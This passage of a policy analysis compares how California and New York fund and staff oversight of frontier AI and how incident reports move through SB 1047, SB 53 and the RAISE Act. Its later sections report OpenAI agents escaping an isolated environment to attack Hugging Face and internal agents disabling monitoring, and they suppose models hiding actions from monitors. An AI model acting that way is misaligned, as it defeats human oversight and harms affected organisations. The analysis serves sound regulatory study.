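The main bills in Congress would leave the states more room to regulate. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but none would override stronger state laws. Under any of them, DIGIT could probably keep its 72-hour deadline and add its own reporting duties. California's Department of Technology might have a federal definition to align with.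 If the new regulator adopted incident reporting rules and Cal OES then designated them, developers could send their reports to the federal government instead of to California.

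## Who pays for oversight?

New York will charge large frontier developers for the cost of overseeing them. California relies mainly on its General Fund, the tax revenue that supports most state services. SB 1047 originally included developer fees, much like New York's law, but legislators removed them along with the Frontier Model Division, which left the bill closer to SB 53.

### The fees that SB 1047 lost

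The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), or SB 1047, included the division's power to charge fees when Wiener introduced it. The July version let the division charge developers for submitting their certifications and levy other fees, as long as the total did not exceed the reasonable costs of running the division and the board. The cap was meant to keep the fees from counting as a tax, since California's constitution generally treats a regulatory charge above the state's reasonable costs as one. A tax needs a two-thirds vote in each house, while SB 1047 needed only a majority.

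Developers' fees would have gone into a Frontier Model Division Programs Fund, but the division could have spent only what the Legislature appropriated from it.

BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* records that both houses' Appropriations committees placed the bill on their suspense files, the Senate's in May and the Assembly's in August. A suspense file holds bills that would cost the state more than a small set amount until the committee can weigh them together. The Assembly committee removed the division when it released the bill, at the stage where cost matters most. But the fees were meant to cover the division's costs, so removing both the division and the fees saved taxpayers less than it seemed to.

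Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported that some of the division's functions moved to GovOps. The California Legislature's final text gave the board and GovOps no fees, dedicated fund or appropriation for this work. GovOps would have had to pay for its yearly rules and guidance from its existing budget or persuade legislators to cover the cost. The amendments therefore moved the cost of the remaining duties from developers to the public.

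The bill offered the Attorney General slightly better funding terms. Civil penalties would have gone into the Public Rights Law Enforcement Special Fund, and the Attorney General could also have recovered legal fees from a losing defendant. But that money would have arrived only after a successful case, and somebody would have had to pay the lawyers and technical experts until then.

The annual audits would probably have cost more than anything GovOps did, but developers would have paid for them.

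### What California expected SB 53 to cost

SB 53 does not charge developers for oversight. Legislators had two different sets of cost estimates for the bill because it changed so much in its last weeks.

The first came from the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 20 August 2025, when the bill still sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, wanted eight posts in its Consumer Protection Section for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. It told the committee that it could carry out the bill only with extra funding.

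The second set followed the September amendments, which moved the reports to Cal OES. It appears in a floor analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which attributes the figures to the Appropriations Committee.

| Body | Estimate in August 2025 | Estimate for the final design |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $1.1 million in 2025–26, then $2 million a year | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands of dollars if it hires staff for enforcement |
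| Cal OES | None given | Possibly low millions of dollars a year, plus one-time costs for staff and IT |
| Department of Technology | None given | Possibly hundreds of thousands of dollars a year |
| GovOps, for the CalCompute plan | $2.5 million in total | $2.5 million in total |

The final design may well cost more than the August one, even though it requires less of developers, because it spreads the work over three agencies instead of one. But the figures are too rough to be sure, and the Cal OES estimate depends almost entirely on how many people the agency decides to hire.

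The Department of Justice's $2 million for eight posts, including the consultants, comes to $250,000 per post. At that rate, $3 million a year would fund 12 posts at Cal OES. The minimum estimate for enforcement would pay for roughly one post, which is very little for a lawsuit against a company with billions in revenue.

Security is another expense. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups warned that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal the internal-use risk summaries, and they wanted "ironclad safeguards" at Cal OES. One break-in could expose the weaknesses of several leading developers at once. Such safeguards cost money every year, but the estimate treats IT mainly as a one-time expense.

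Senators voting on the final bill had worse information than Assembly members. The Senate floor analysis described the new role for Cal OES but repeated the August figures, including the eight Department of Justice posts for work that had mostly moved elsewhere. It gave no estimate for Cal OES or the Department of Technology. It also noted that SB 53 appropriated no money, so each agency had to find the money in its own budget or ask for more in the next state budget.

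### A small item in very large budgets

The Department of Technology did seek an SB 53 item in the 2026–27 budget. A subcommittee of the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) listed the item on its 23 April agenda among those to be voted on without discussion.

The totals for the other two agencies are so large that a reader can't tell from them whether anyone at either agency works on frontier AI full-time. The governor's January proposal gave Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to another agenda from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review. Most of that money is for grants and special programs. Spending of $3 million on SB 53 would be a tenth of one percent of the total. The Department of Justice was to have 6,093 positions, 11 fewer than the year before, and $19 million less from the General Fund, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).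 The eight posts it wanted in August 2025 would be about one in every 760.

AI companies help pay for this oversight indirectly. The California Senate Republican Caucus' *2026-27 Enacted Budget* attributes the state's improved finances partly to tax revenue associated with the AI industry. It puts General Fund spending at a record $251 billion and calls the growth unsustainable. The caucus is in the minority and has reason to criticize the budget, but California's tax revenue swings sharply with the stock market. If AI shares fell, the state could have to cut spending at the same time as developers were looking for savings in their own safety teams.

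A more powerful regulator would cost far more. The AI commission in the proposed ballot measure would review companies' protection plans, evaluate proposed expansions of AI capability, certify independent evaluators and issue emergency orders. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the commission would likely cost tens of millions of dollars a year, perhaps ten times the estimate for Cal OES, and that fees, assessments and penalties would cover most of it. The testing and shutdown powers that GovOps recommended in November 2026 would also raise California's costs, and legislators who adopt them will have to decide again whether developers should pay.

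### How New York's assessment works

New York has already decided that large frontier developers should pay. Under §1428(4) of the New York State Senate's S8828, DFS charges them "in pro rata shares" for the operating expenses of administering the RAISE Act, "including all direct and indirect costs". Direct costs might include the salary of an analyst who reads incident reports, and indirect costs might include part of the rent, payroll services and legal advice that DIGIT shares with the rest of DFS.

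The charge has no fixed ceiling, but DFS can recover only the cost of administering the Act. DIGIT also has a wider job in online safety, so if its deputy director spends half the week on frontier developers and half on other digital services, DFS should bill the developers for only half the salary. The Attorney General's ASSET unit probably falls outside the charge too, because its costs are not operating expenses of DFS. Smaller frontier developers pay nothing, so the large ones also cover the cost of handling their reports.

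The penalty for late payment is weak. DIGIT's daily fine covers only missing or false disclosure statements. For an unpaid bill, DIGIT may, after notice and a hearing, impose "an amount equal to the assessments owed". This could mean that the developer owes double its original bill, or merely that the state can collect the debt, in which case a company would lose almost nothing by paying late.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify in proportion to what. It could be revenue, the number of frontier models, computing power or something else. The shares could also be equal, if each developer counts as one unit. DFS could settle the question by regulation.

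DFS has long levied charges of this kind. Section 206 of New York's Financial Services Law, which governs its ordinary assessments, uses much the same language about direct and indirect costs as the RAISE Act. Under Section 206, insurers share the cost of insurance regulation in proportion to the premiums they receive on New York business. For banks, the superintendent chooses proportions that are "just and reasonable". The RAISE Act has neither the insurers' formula nor the banks' standard.

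The closest precedent is DFS's charges on virtual currency firms. The legislature let DFS charge these firms for supervising them in 2022, and DFS adopted a regulation setting out how it would do so in 2023, about eight years after it began licensing them.

### An invented example

Suppose that DIGIT's work under the RAISE Act costs $6 million a year and that six large frontier developers register. The companies, their revenues and the budget are all invented.

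| Company | Annual revenue | Equal shares | Shares by revenue | Shares by revenue if A and B do not pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 billion | $1,000,000 | $3,600,000 | – |
| B | $150 billion | $1,000,000 | $1,800,000 | – |
| C | $30 billion | $1,000,000 | $360,000 | $3,600,000 |
| D | $15 billion | $1,000,000 | $180,000 | $1,800,000 |
| E | $4 billion | $1,000,000 | $48,000 | $480,000 |
| F | $1 billion | $1,000,000 | $12,000 | $120,000 |
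| Total | $500 billion | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 |

A company's share by revenue is its revenue divided by the total, multiplied by $6 million. Company C has $30 billion of the $500 billion, or 6%, so it pays $360,000.

Company F pays 83 times as much under equal shares as it does under shares based on revenue. A charge of $1 million is 0.1% of its revenue, which is unlikely to ruin it but could matter to a young company that is losing money. Equal shares would also create a sharp jump in charges at the Act's threshold. A seventh company that had just passed $500 million in revenue would go from paying nothing to paying about $857,000, compared with about $6,000 if shares were based on revenue.

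Revenue reflects a company's ability to pay better than it reflects how much oversight work the company creates. Company A might earn most of its money from advertising and phones, while Company C only trains frontier models and files most of the incident reports, but Company A would still pay ten times as much. DFS could count only revenue from frontier models, or only revenue from New York customers, as it does with insurers' premiums. But a model used only in-house earns no revenue directly, and companies that sell many products could dispute which sales to count.

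Charging developers by workload would be a mistake, even if it looks fairer. If each incident report raised a developer's bill, the developer would have a reason to withhold reports that the law leaves optional. Charging a flat minimum and dividing the rest by revenue would avoid that incentive and soften the cliff.

In the last column, A and B don't register. DIGIT's costs stay the same, so the remaining companies pay more. Each one's share rises tenfold if costs are divided by revenue, but only from $1 million to $1.5 million if they are divided equally.

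Failing to register shouldn't exempt a company from paying, because §1428(4) applies to large frontier developers whether or not they have filed. DFS could bill Company A once it established that A met the definition. That may take some work, since private companies needn't publish their revenue and few developers disclose how much computing they use. The companies that do pay would have a good reason to tell DIGIT about a rival that hadn't registered.

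### Does the industry's money buy influence?

If shares follow revenue, Company A in the example provides 60% of DIGIT's income for this work. Even with equal shares, each company provides about 17%. A regulator that relies on so few companies for income might be reluctant to upset one of them.

The federal Office of Thrift Supervision got its income from fees it charged the savings banks it oversaw, and the largest, Washington Mutual, paid 12% to 15% of the total. A US Senate investigation found in 2011 that the office had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years without forcing it to correct them. Washington Mutual collapsed in 2008, and Congress abolished the office in 2010.

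Money was probably not the only cause, because the office's leaders also believed in light regulation. Banks could also switch federal regulators by changing their type of charter, so a strict regulator could lose income to a lenient one. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 and began paying its fees there.

AI developers can't do that to DFS. A developer that also registers in Illinois still has to pay New York for as long as it operates in New York. If it withdraws from the state, DFS can divide the same costs among the remaining developers. DFS would lose funding only if so many companies left that the rest couldn't reasonably pay.

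Public funding doesn't remove the industry's influence either. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight regulated just two companies, the mortgage giants Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They paid for it through assessments, but it could spend only what Congress appropriated each year. In 2006 the office reported that Fannie Mae had tried to obstruct its investigation of the company's accounts. It found that Fannie Mae's lobbyists had sought wording in a spending bill that would cut the office's money until its director was replaced. The office was a party to this dispute, but Congress saw enough of a problem that in 2008 it gave the office's successor control over its own assessments and spending.

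That history is an argument against the fund in the early versions of SB 1047. Developers would have paid the fees, but any of them could have lobbied legislators to keep the division from spending the money. California's current arrangement has the same weakness, and money for Cal OES or the Department of Justice also competes with every other use of the General Fund.

New York's office is only partly better protected. The state constitution requires the legislature to appropriate money before an agency spends it, so DFS can't avoid the yearly budget altogether. But the savings from cutting DIGIT's work on frontier AI would go almost entirely to developers rather than taxpayers, so a budget shortfall would give the state little reason to cut it. The governor and the superintendent could still keep the office small, and developers will have a direct financial reason to ask them to.

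The private auditors in SB 1047 would have been more dependent on developers than any of these offices, because a developer could have replaced an auditor that was too strict but can't replace DFS. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 crisis, when they gave high ratings to risky mortgage securities and were paid by the banks that issued them. California's new verification organizations will have the same problem if developers may choose and pay their own.

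The more practical danger for DIGIT is that a few companies will know much more about its budget than the public does. They will see their bills and can complain about each increase, while outsiders may not know how many analysts the office has. DFS could correct this by publishing DIGIT's budget, staff numbers and the formula for each company's share every year. The RAISE Act doesn't require it to publish any of them.

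## Who in these bodies understands frontier models?

As of early December 2026, neither California nor New York appears to have publicly named a reviewer who has trained or tested frontier models. New York has announced one full-time hire, a compliance lawyer, and has launched a research center whose scientists could help him. California relies on a cybersecurity team. SB 1047 would have put experts on its Board of Frontier Models, but would not have given them the right to see developers' incident reports.

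### What a reviewer has to know

The workload is small but difficult. If ten large developers each send a risk summary every quarter, an office would receive 40 a year, or fewer than one a week. Half a dozen people could read them all closely if they had the right skills.

Suppose a developer's published framework commits it to extra safeguards once a model gives significant help to someone making a biological weapon. A good reviewer will want to know what the developer compares that help with (a search engine, a textbook, last year's model), which test measures it, and who in the company decides that the model has reached that threshold. SB 53 gives the reviewer little to check the answers against. The California State Assembly's analysis notes that the law sets no particular standards for these disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic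 risks. The state penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, so a company that promises only "appropriate" measures has committed to almost nothing. A lawyer can spot wording that vague, but it takes a scientist to judge whether the company's test would detect a dangerous model.

The summaries of risk from in-house use are harder to review. Developers must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of that risk, according to the text quoted on its website, so a company that does little testing will not have much to report. A developer can also replace the quarterly schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling Cal OES in writing, and staff there must decide whether, for example, once a year is reasonable.

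Test results can also be hard to interpret. A summary might report that a model showed no sign of sabotaging its developer's research, but that means little if the model could tell it was being tested, if the testers gave it fewer tools than it has in daily use, or if engineers have since replaced it. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Models soon score so well on a benchmark that it stops being informative, results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate may not stay valid for a system that keeps changing.

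Incident reports call for a different skill, which is noticing what is missing. The four items that SB 53 requires in a report, set out in the statutory text on the legal website CounselStack, don't include the model's name or whether it is still running. Imagine a report that a model doing in-house programming switched off the software that monitored it. An experienced reviewer would ask at least these questions:

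- Which version was it, and do customers have access to it?
- How many copies were running, and did any others do the same thing?
- How long did the company take to notice?
- What do the logs show about why the model did it, and has the company kept them?
- Has the company stopped using the model, or only ended that one session?

An official who has never worked with AI agents might not think to ask about other copies of an agent, though the Hugging Face break-in involved many agents at once. Neither office has an express power to demand answers, so for now both depend heavily on asking good questions.

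### Experts on a board

Of the three measures, only SB 1047 would have required expert members. It reserved seats on the Board of Frontier Models for specialists in weapons, AI safety and cybersecurity and for two academics with AI expertise. The two enacted laws reserve no post for an AI expert, so a governor could staff the work entirely with generalists.

The plan's weakness was that the experts would have approved rules without seeing the evidence from developers' reports. A biologist on the board might have noticed that a draft audit rule omitted an important kind of test, but might never have heard that a model had failed it.

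The single weapons expert could also have come from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear work, so a nuclear physicist who knew little about viruses would have qualified. With no staff beyond an executive officer, the board would have had nobody to fill such gaps. The Frontier Model Division could have hired several specialists to read the companies' filings, so removing it took more expertise out of the bill than the three new expert seats added.

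### California's cybersecurity team and its lawyers

When Newsom signed SB 53, Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* asked whether Cal OES would know what to do with reports of deceptive AI systems and whether the Attorney General's office had the expertise to evaluate a safety framework. More than a year later, there is little public evidence on either question.

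At Cal OES, the reports go to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. According to the text on CounselStack, state law makes the center's Cyber Incident Response Team the lead unit for detecting, reporting and responding to cyber threats, and directs the center to improve digital forensics. Some of that experience is useful here, since people who investigate intrusions know how to preserve logs and have read many evasive accounts from recently hacked companies, but it helps much less with deceptive models or biological weapons.

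Cal OES does not appear to have advertised for AI specialists, announced a contract with a university or a testing company, or named the people who read the reports. There may be a decent reason to withhold the names, since identifying the people who can read the internal-use summaries would help anyone who wanted to steal them, but Cal OES could publish the readers' qualifications without creating that risk.

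The Department of Justice doesn't appear to have publicly identified its SB 53 staff either. The best clue to its plans is its August 2025 staffing request, which included outside consultants. Under that plan, the department would have bought much of its AI expertise as needed. Lawyers normally hire expert witnesses for a lawsuit, but this approach works less well before one, when somebody has to read a company's framework and notice that the company isn't following it.

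California could get outside help. SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass incident reports to the federal government, so it could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing body within NIST, to look at a puzzling one. No standing arrangement for this seems to be public. The state's universities also have many of the world's best AI researchers, and the state drew on them for the 2025 working group. But that group advised on what a law should contain, and nobody has given its members, or any other academics, a regular job helping Cal OES with the reports.

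The state seems to be counting on private verification organizations, which can hire testers without civil-service pay scales. This fits the reference to leveraging industry expertise in SB 53's opening findings, reproduced by AGORA. But officials will still have to decide which organizations are competent, and a state with no testers of its own will struggle to tell a demanding verifier from one that markets itself well.

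### New York's first hire

Marc Gilman, DIGIT's deputy director, will oversee the rollout of the RAISE Act. Hochul introduced him on 21 September 2026. Spangler describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance as an adjunct at Fordham's law school. He previously headed compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

Gilman's background suits the office's first months, when DIGIT has to register companies, design forms, set up confidential channels and perhaps draft regulations. As a former compliance chief, he knows how companies interpret a regulator's questions when they don't want to answer them. He also doesn't come from a company he will oversee, since Theta Lake isn't a frontier developer. His published biography doesn't mention experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, but a deputy director can do without it if his staff have it.

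It isn't clear that anyone in these bodies does. DIGIT does not appear to have announced a director or any later hires by early December, less than a month before the Act takes effect. DFS staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI started the project before Gilman arrived, so he isn't working alone. But the office will need at least one person who has run evaluations of frontier models, preferably before the first incident report arrives.

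The head of the Attorney General's new AI unit, Cristy Phillips, is also a lawyer. She was special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, according to StateScoop. The unit is supposed to supply technical expertise to other investigations, so it will presumably try to hire some of the same people as DIGIT.

### The research center at Binghamton

New York is addressing the shortage of scientists through the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research (NYCAIRR), which Governor Hochul launched on 10 November 2026. She had announced it in January, with $25 million from the state and $30 million from donors led by Tom Secunda, a Bloomberg co-founder and Binghamton alumnus. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) calls the donation the largest academic gift in Binghamton University's history.

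The center will bring together more than 80 scientists, who will stay at their own institutions around the state, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026). They will be able to use Empire AI, a $500 million public-private computing project for research. The interim co-directors are Greg Morrisett, dean of Cornell Tech, and Jeannette Wing, Columbia University's executive vice president for research, according to Keswani's *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety research center* (2026). Both are computer scientists known partly for work on proving that software does what its designers intend. Both already have demanding jobs, so the choice of permanent directors will matter a good deal.

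The state plans to recruit nationally, and its list of fields matches DFS's gaps rather well:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
- formal verification, which means proving that a system behaves as specified
- complex systems that act on their own
- hardware security and privacy
- how models work inside, and how to align their behavior with intended goals
- AI for scientific research, and biosecurity

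A financial regulator would have trouble attracting specialists in most of these subjects. The center also plans to train AI safety experts (Spangler, 2026, *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says*), but anyone who starts a doctorate there next year won't be able to help DIGIT much until the 2030s.

The center is relevant to the RAISE Act because of its link with DIGIT. FingerLakes1.com reports that the two will work together at the state's request, and Telecompaper's *New AI safety research centre launched in New York State* lists safety frameworks among the things the center's researchers will evaluate. Frameworks are a sensible place to begin because they are public. If a developer's test for biological risk is badly designed, a biosecurity researcher can tell DIGIT why and suggest what to ask the company.

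Confidential documents will be harder to share with academics. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT share risk summaries with other governmental entities, which may include Binghamton, a state university, but probably not Columbia, a private one. DIGIT could perhaps bring in individual scientists as consultants and authorize them to read particular summaries. It should not circulate the summaries to 80 people on a dozen campuses. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies, and a collection of the developers' own risk assessments would attract some of the same attention.

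The center does not seem to have any right to test unreleased models. Article 44-B gives DIGIT no express power to inspect models that it could share with the center. The scientists can study models that are on sale or whose weights anyone can download. They can also ask for access before release, but companies currently decide whether to grant it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and do so under a non-disclosure agreement that covers one release at a time.

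This severely limits the center's usefulness. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* reports that its researchers will examine whether systems can produce dangerous results, but public versions of models carry safeguards that refuse many dangerous requests. To find out what a model can do if somebody gets past those safeguards, testers usually want a version without them, which only the developer can supply. Developers' terms of use also tend to forbid attempts to get help with weapons, so a researcher who tried without permission could lose their account. Testing products on the market also gives DIGIT no direct information about models that a company uses only in-house, which are the subject of the quarterly summaries. Hochul said the stakes were too high to take AI companies at their word, but her center will often have little besides their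 word to rely on when assessing unreleased models.

### How small is this?

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, is a useful comparison. In 2025 it said it had more than 100 technical staff and funding of £66 million (about $90 million) a year. By the end of that year it had tested more than 30 models.

Congress set aside up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that became CAISI. StateScoop reports that a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million a year for it. State lawmakers have urged Congress to reject the draft because it would override state AI laws. Passing it could strengthen the federal testers while removing some of the state offices they might have helped.

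| Body | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | £66 million a year in 2025 |
| CAISI | – | Up to $10 million in 2024; a draft bill would authorize $100 million a year |
| NYCAIRR | More than 80 scientists, based at their own institutions | $55 million to start, plus Empire AI computing and other state support |
| DIGIT | One announced full-time hire, plus DFS staff | Its developers' charges have no published total |
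| Cal OES | No AI reviewers publicly named | Estimated at possibly low millions of dollars a year |

New York's 80 scientists look comparable to the British institute's 100, but they are not employees whom a director can assign to an urgent report. The $55 million is starting capital. Spread over five years, it would come to $11 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget.

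The states don't need to match that, because they have set themselves a smaller task. The British institute designs and runs its own tests, which takes a lot of engineers and computing. Cal OES and DIGIT mostly have to read what developers write about their own tests. A team of six to twelve could do that, and the amount estimated for Cal OES would probably pay for one. If California adopts GovOps's November recommendations for independent testing and an emergency shutdown power, it will need a much bigger team or a very reliable arrangement with another organization's team.

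### Can a state pay enough?

People who understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them than in state government. In 2025 Anthropic was advertising research jobs with salaries above $300,000, and shares in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy call people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, inside and outside government, and say that this expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. States also have trouble staffing less specialized work. In a November 2026 survey of state technology chiefs that StateScoop describes, 75% named insufficient staffing as a major challenge in overseeing AI, and 56% had no dedicated AI budget. Those officials mainly manage the government's own use of AI, which many ordinary IT professionals are qualified to do.

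The British experience suggests that the objection is true, but that some researchers will accept a pay cut for work they think is important. The UK institute's advertisements in 2025 offered its most senior researchers about £145,000, roughly half of it as a special allowance on top of the normal civil-service salary. That is well below what the laboratories pay, but the institute still recruited people such as Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, who had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

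But the institute could also offer them early access to models, a lot of computing power and a hundred colleagues who do similar work. DIGIT can offer a job at a financial regulator, reading summaries of other people's tests. A scientist who would take a large pay cut to test the newest models may not take one to read summaries. So DIGIT's lack of a right to access models probably hurts recruitment as well as oversight, and higher salaries alone wouldn't fix that.

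New York's best option is to hire the center's scientists as consultants to review filings. The universities already pay them, and DIGIT needs each of them for only a few days at a time. DFS can probably add their fees to the operating costs it charges developers. California has no such source of income, but it could share the work with New York. Narayan's proposed channel for sharing reports between states could also be used to share analysis. Most large developers will send much the same documents to both offices, and it makes little sense for two understaffed teams to review them separately.

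A few experts can also do more for an office than they could a couple of years ago, because AI models are now good at comparing long documents and finding what has changed. But the strongest models belong to the companies that the office oversees, and DIGIT could hardly enter one developer's confidential summary into a rival's chatbot. It could instead run a downloadable model on its own machines, which would be somewhat weaker but good enough for much of this work.

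### Would experts from industry bring its views?

If most people who understand frontier models have worked for frontier developers, an office that hires experts will also bring in the industry's habits of thought. A former lab researcher may accept a weak test because everybody used it, or be lenient with a company that might later offer them a job. The same concern applies to the seats that SB 1047 would have reserved for the AI industry and the open-source community.

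A public majority gives a board some protection against industry influence. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, requires its public governors to outnumber its industry ones. The Council on Foreign Relations article says there is still concern about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire their own conflicts of interest and the board slowly loses sight of the public's priorities. On the Board of Frontier Models, one industry member among nine could not have done much alone. An academic with a research grant from a developer would have been harder to classify. The bill barred members from having a financial interest in the regulated companies, but a grant to a university laboratory probably would not have counted.

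Ordinary ethics rules cover part of the problem for staff. New York generally bars former state employees from appearing before their old agency for two years, and California has a similar one-year ban on paid lobbying. These rules make it harder to leave DIGIT and soon afterward argue a developer's case to it, but they don't stop anyone from taking a research job at the same developer. Researchers who join from a private company may also own stock in it that is hard to sell, and a strict rule against owning it could exclude the people the office most needs. A reasonable compromise would be to keep these researchers away from their former employer's filings, at least until they no longer own the shares.

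Hiring nobody from industry is a poor response to the serious risk of capture. When an office without experts needs to understand a technical summary, the easiest way is to call the company that wrote it. The company will then choose which comparisons to offer and which problems to call routine, and nobody in the office will be able to contradict it. Someone who has worked in the industry can at least recognize an answer that would not have satisfied the company's own engineers.

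New York's arrangement has an advantage that may be accidental. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend that industry money should not influence what counts as "safe" and "tested". Developers will pay for DIGIT, but the center's announced funding comes from the state and philanthropists. If the center publishes its own criteria for a good framework, DIGIT can question companies using a standard they neither wrote nor paid for.

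## What happens when a safety incident is reported?

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a state office must review a developer's report of a critical safety incident, but neither law specifies what the state must do next. The Attorney General can sue under these laws only if the developer violated one of its duties.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California's Attorney General investigated OpenAI and sued it under older laws. The state's reporting system had no visible role in the response.

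### A report's path through each system

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027 a large developer discovers that one of its frontier models has been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Although the model hasn't hurt anyone, its behavior fits the deception clause in the definition of a critical safety incident, so the developer must report it in both states.

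The developer must report the incident to DIGIT by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, but can wait until Tuesday 16 March to report it to Cal OES. SB 1047 would have required a report to California's Attorney General by that Thursday.

California's deadline is longer than New York's, and its starting point is less clear. The 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a developer could argue that it had not discovered the incident until its internal investigation ended. In New York, and under SB 1047, the 72 hours can start as soon as the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

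The table compares the final text of SB 1047 from the California Legislature, the reporting section of SB 53 as reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the text of S8828, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, from the New York State Senate.

| Step | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Developer of a covered model | Any frontier developer | Any frontier developer |
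| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk to life | No separate rule | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives the report | Attorney General | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Who must review it | Nobody expressly | Cal OES | DIGIT |
| Who else may receive it | Not specified | Legislature, governor, federal government, "appropriate state agencies" | Other governmental entities; DIGIT must consider the Attorney General |
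| Express exemption from public-records law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can sue under the law | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

SB 1047 would have exempted safety protocols and audit reports from California's public-records law, but not incident reports. A journalist could have requested one, although the Attorney General might have refused under the general exemption for investigation files.

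The 24-hour rule applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. But except in cases of deception, an event counts as a critical safety incident only after it has caused harm. If an AI agent escaped human control in a hospital's computer network, these two laws might not require the developer to warn anyone until a patient was harmed. SB 1047 had no 24-hour rule, but its lower threshold would probably have required the developer to report the same event to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

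Once the report arrives, an official has to decide how urgent it is. Ziosi and colleagues list how California sorts incident information among the early choices that will shape the state's risk management for years. Neither statute sets a deadline for the review, and neither office appears to have published a procedure for it, so in the March example, the DIGIT reviewer could phone the developer's registered contact that afternoon or leave the report until April.

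### Was the Hugging Face break-in a reportable incident?

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and, as Narayan describes, had turned off safeguards that normally block high-risk cyber activity. The agents escaped from an environment meant to isolate them and attacked Hugging Face's systems. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

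About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's complaint, as summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets, but the company found no effect on other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

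The RAISE Act was not yet in force, but it shares SB 53's definition, so a similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same questions.

| Test | Did the break-in meet it? |
|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE: tampering with or theft of a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No; the attack injured nobody |
| SB 53 and RAISE: harm from a catastrophic risk that came true | Almost certainly not; there is no sign of damage near $1 billion |
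| SB 53 and RAISE: loss of control that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but without any injuries |
| SB 53 and RAISE: deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |
| SB 1047: an event that demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm in one of four listed ways | Probably |

Pho reports that, in California's view, the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Constantin, citing Politico, also reports that it fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules.

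That is the natural reading of the first three tests, but the deception clause is less clear. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive the company, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. But escaping from a sealed environment isn't necessarily deceptive, so the state would have had to show that the agents misled OpenAI or its monitoring systems.

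It would also have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents jointly attacking a real company is decent evidence that something much worse could happen. OpenAI could answer that stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage.

A later discovery at OpenAI may come closer to the definition. Boone reports that, according to the complaint, the company disclosed in early October that agents it used internally were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were apparently doing real work rather than being tested. If they used deception to do this, and if it materially increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI had 15 days to tell Cal OES, but it is not publicly known whether it did.

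SB 1047 would probably have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Its list of reportable incidents included a model acting autonomously in a way no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls, and the break-in seems to have involved both. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the attack "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, such as $500 million of damage. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026), the break-in is also reportable under the EU's AI Act, although future incidents may not be.

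Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. OpenAI wants the law to cover conduct that could breach another organization's security and compromise its confidential information, which would include the Hugging Face incident. But SB 53's definition of an incident already isn't limited to released models, so the larger gap is that it requires injury or enormous damage. OpenAI's wording also wouldn't cover an agent that disabled monitoring within the company, which may be a better warning of a future loss of control.

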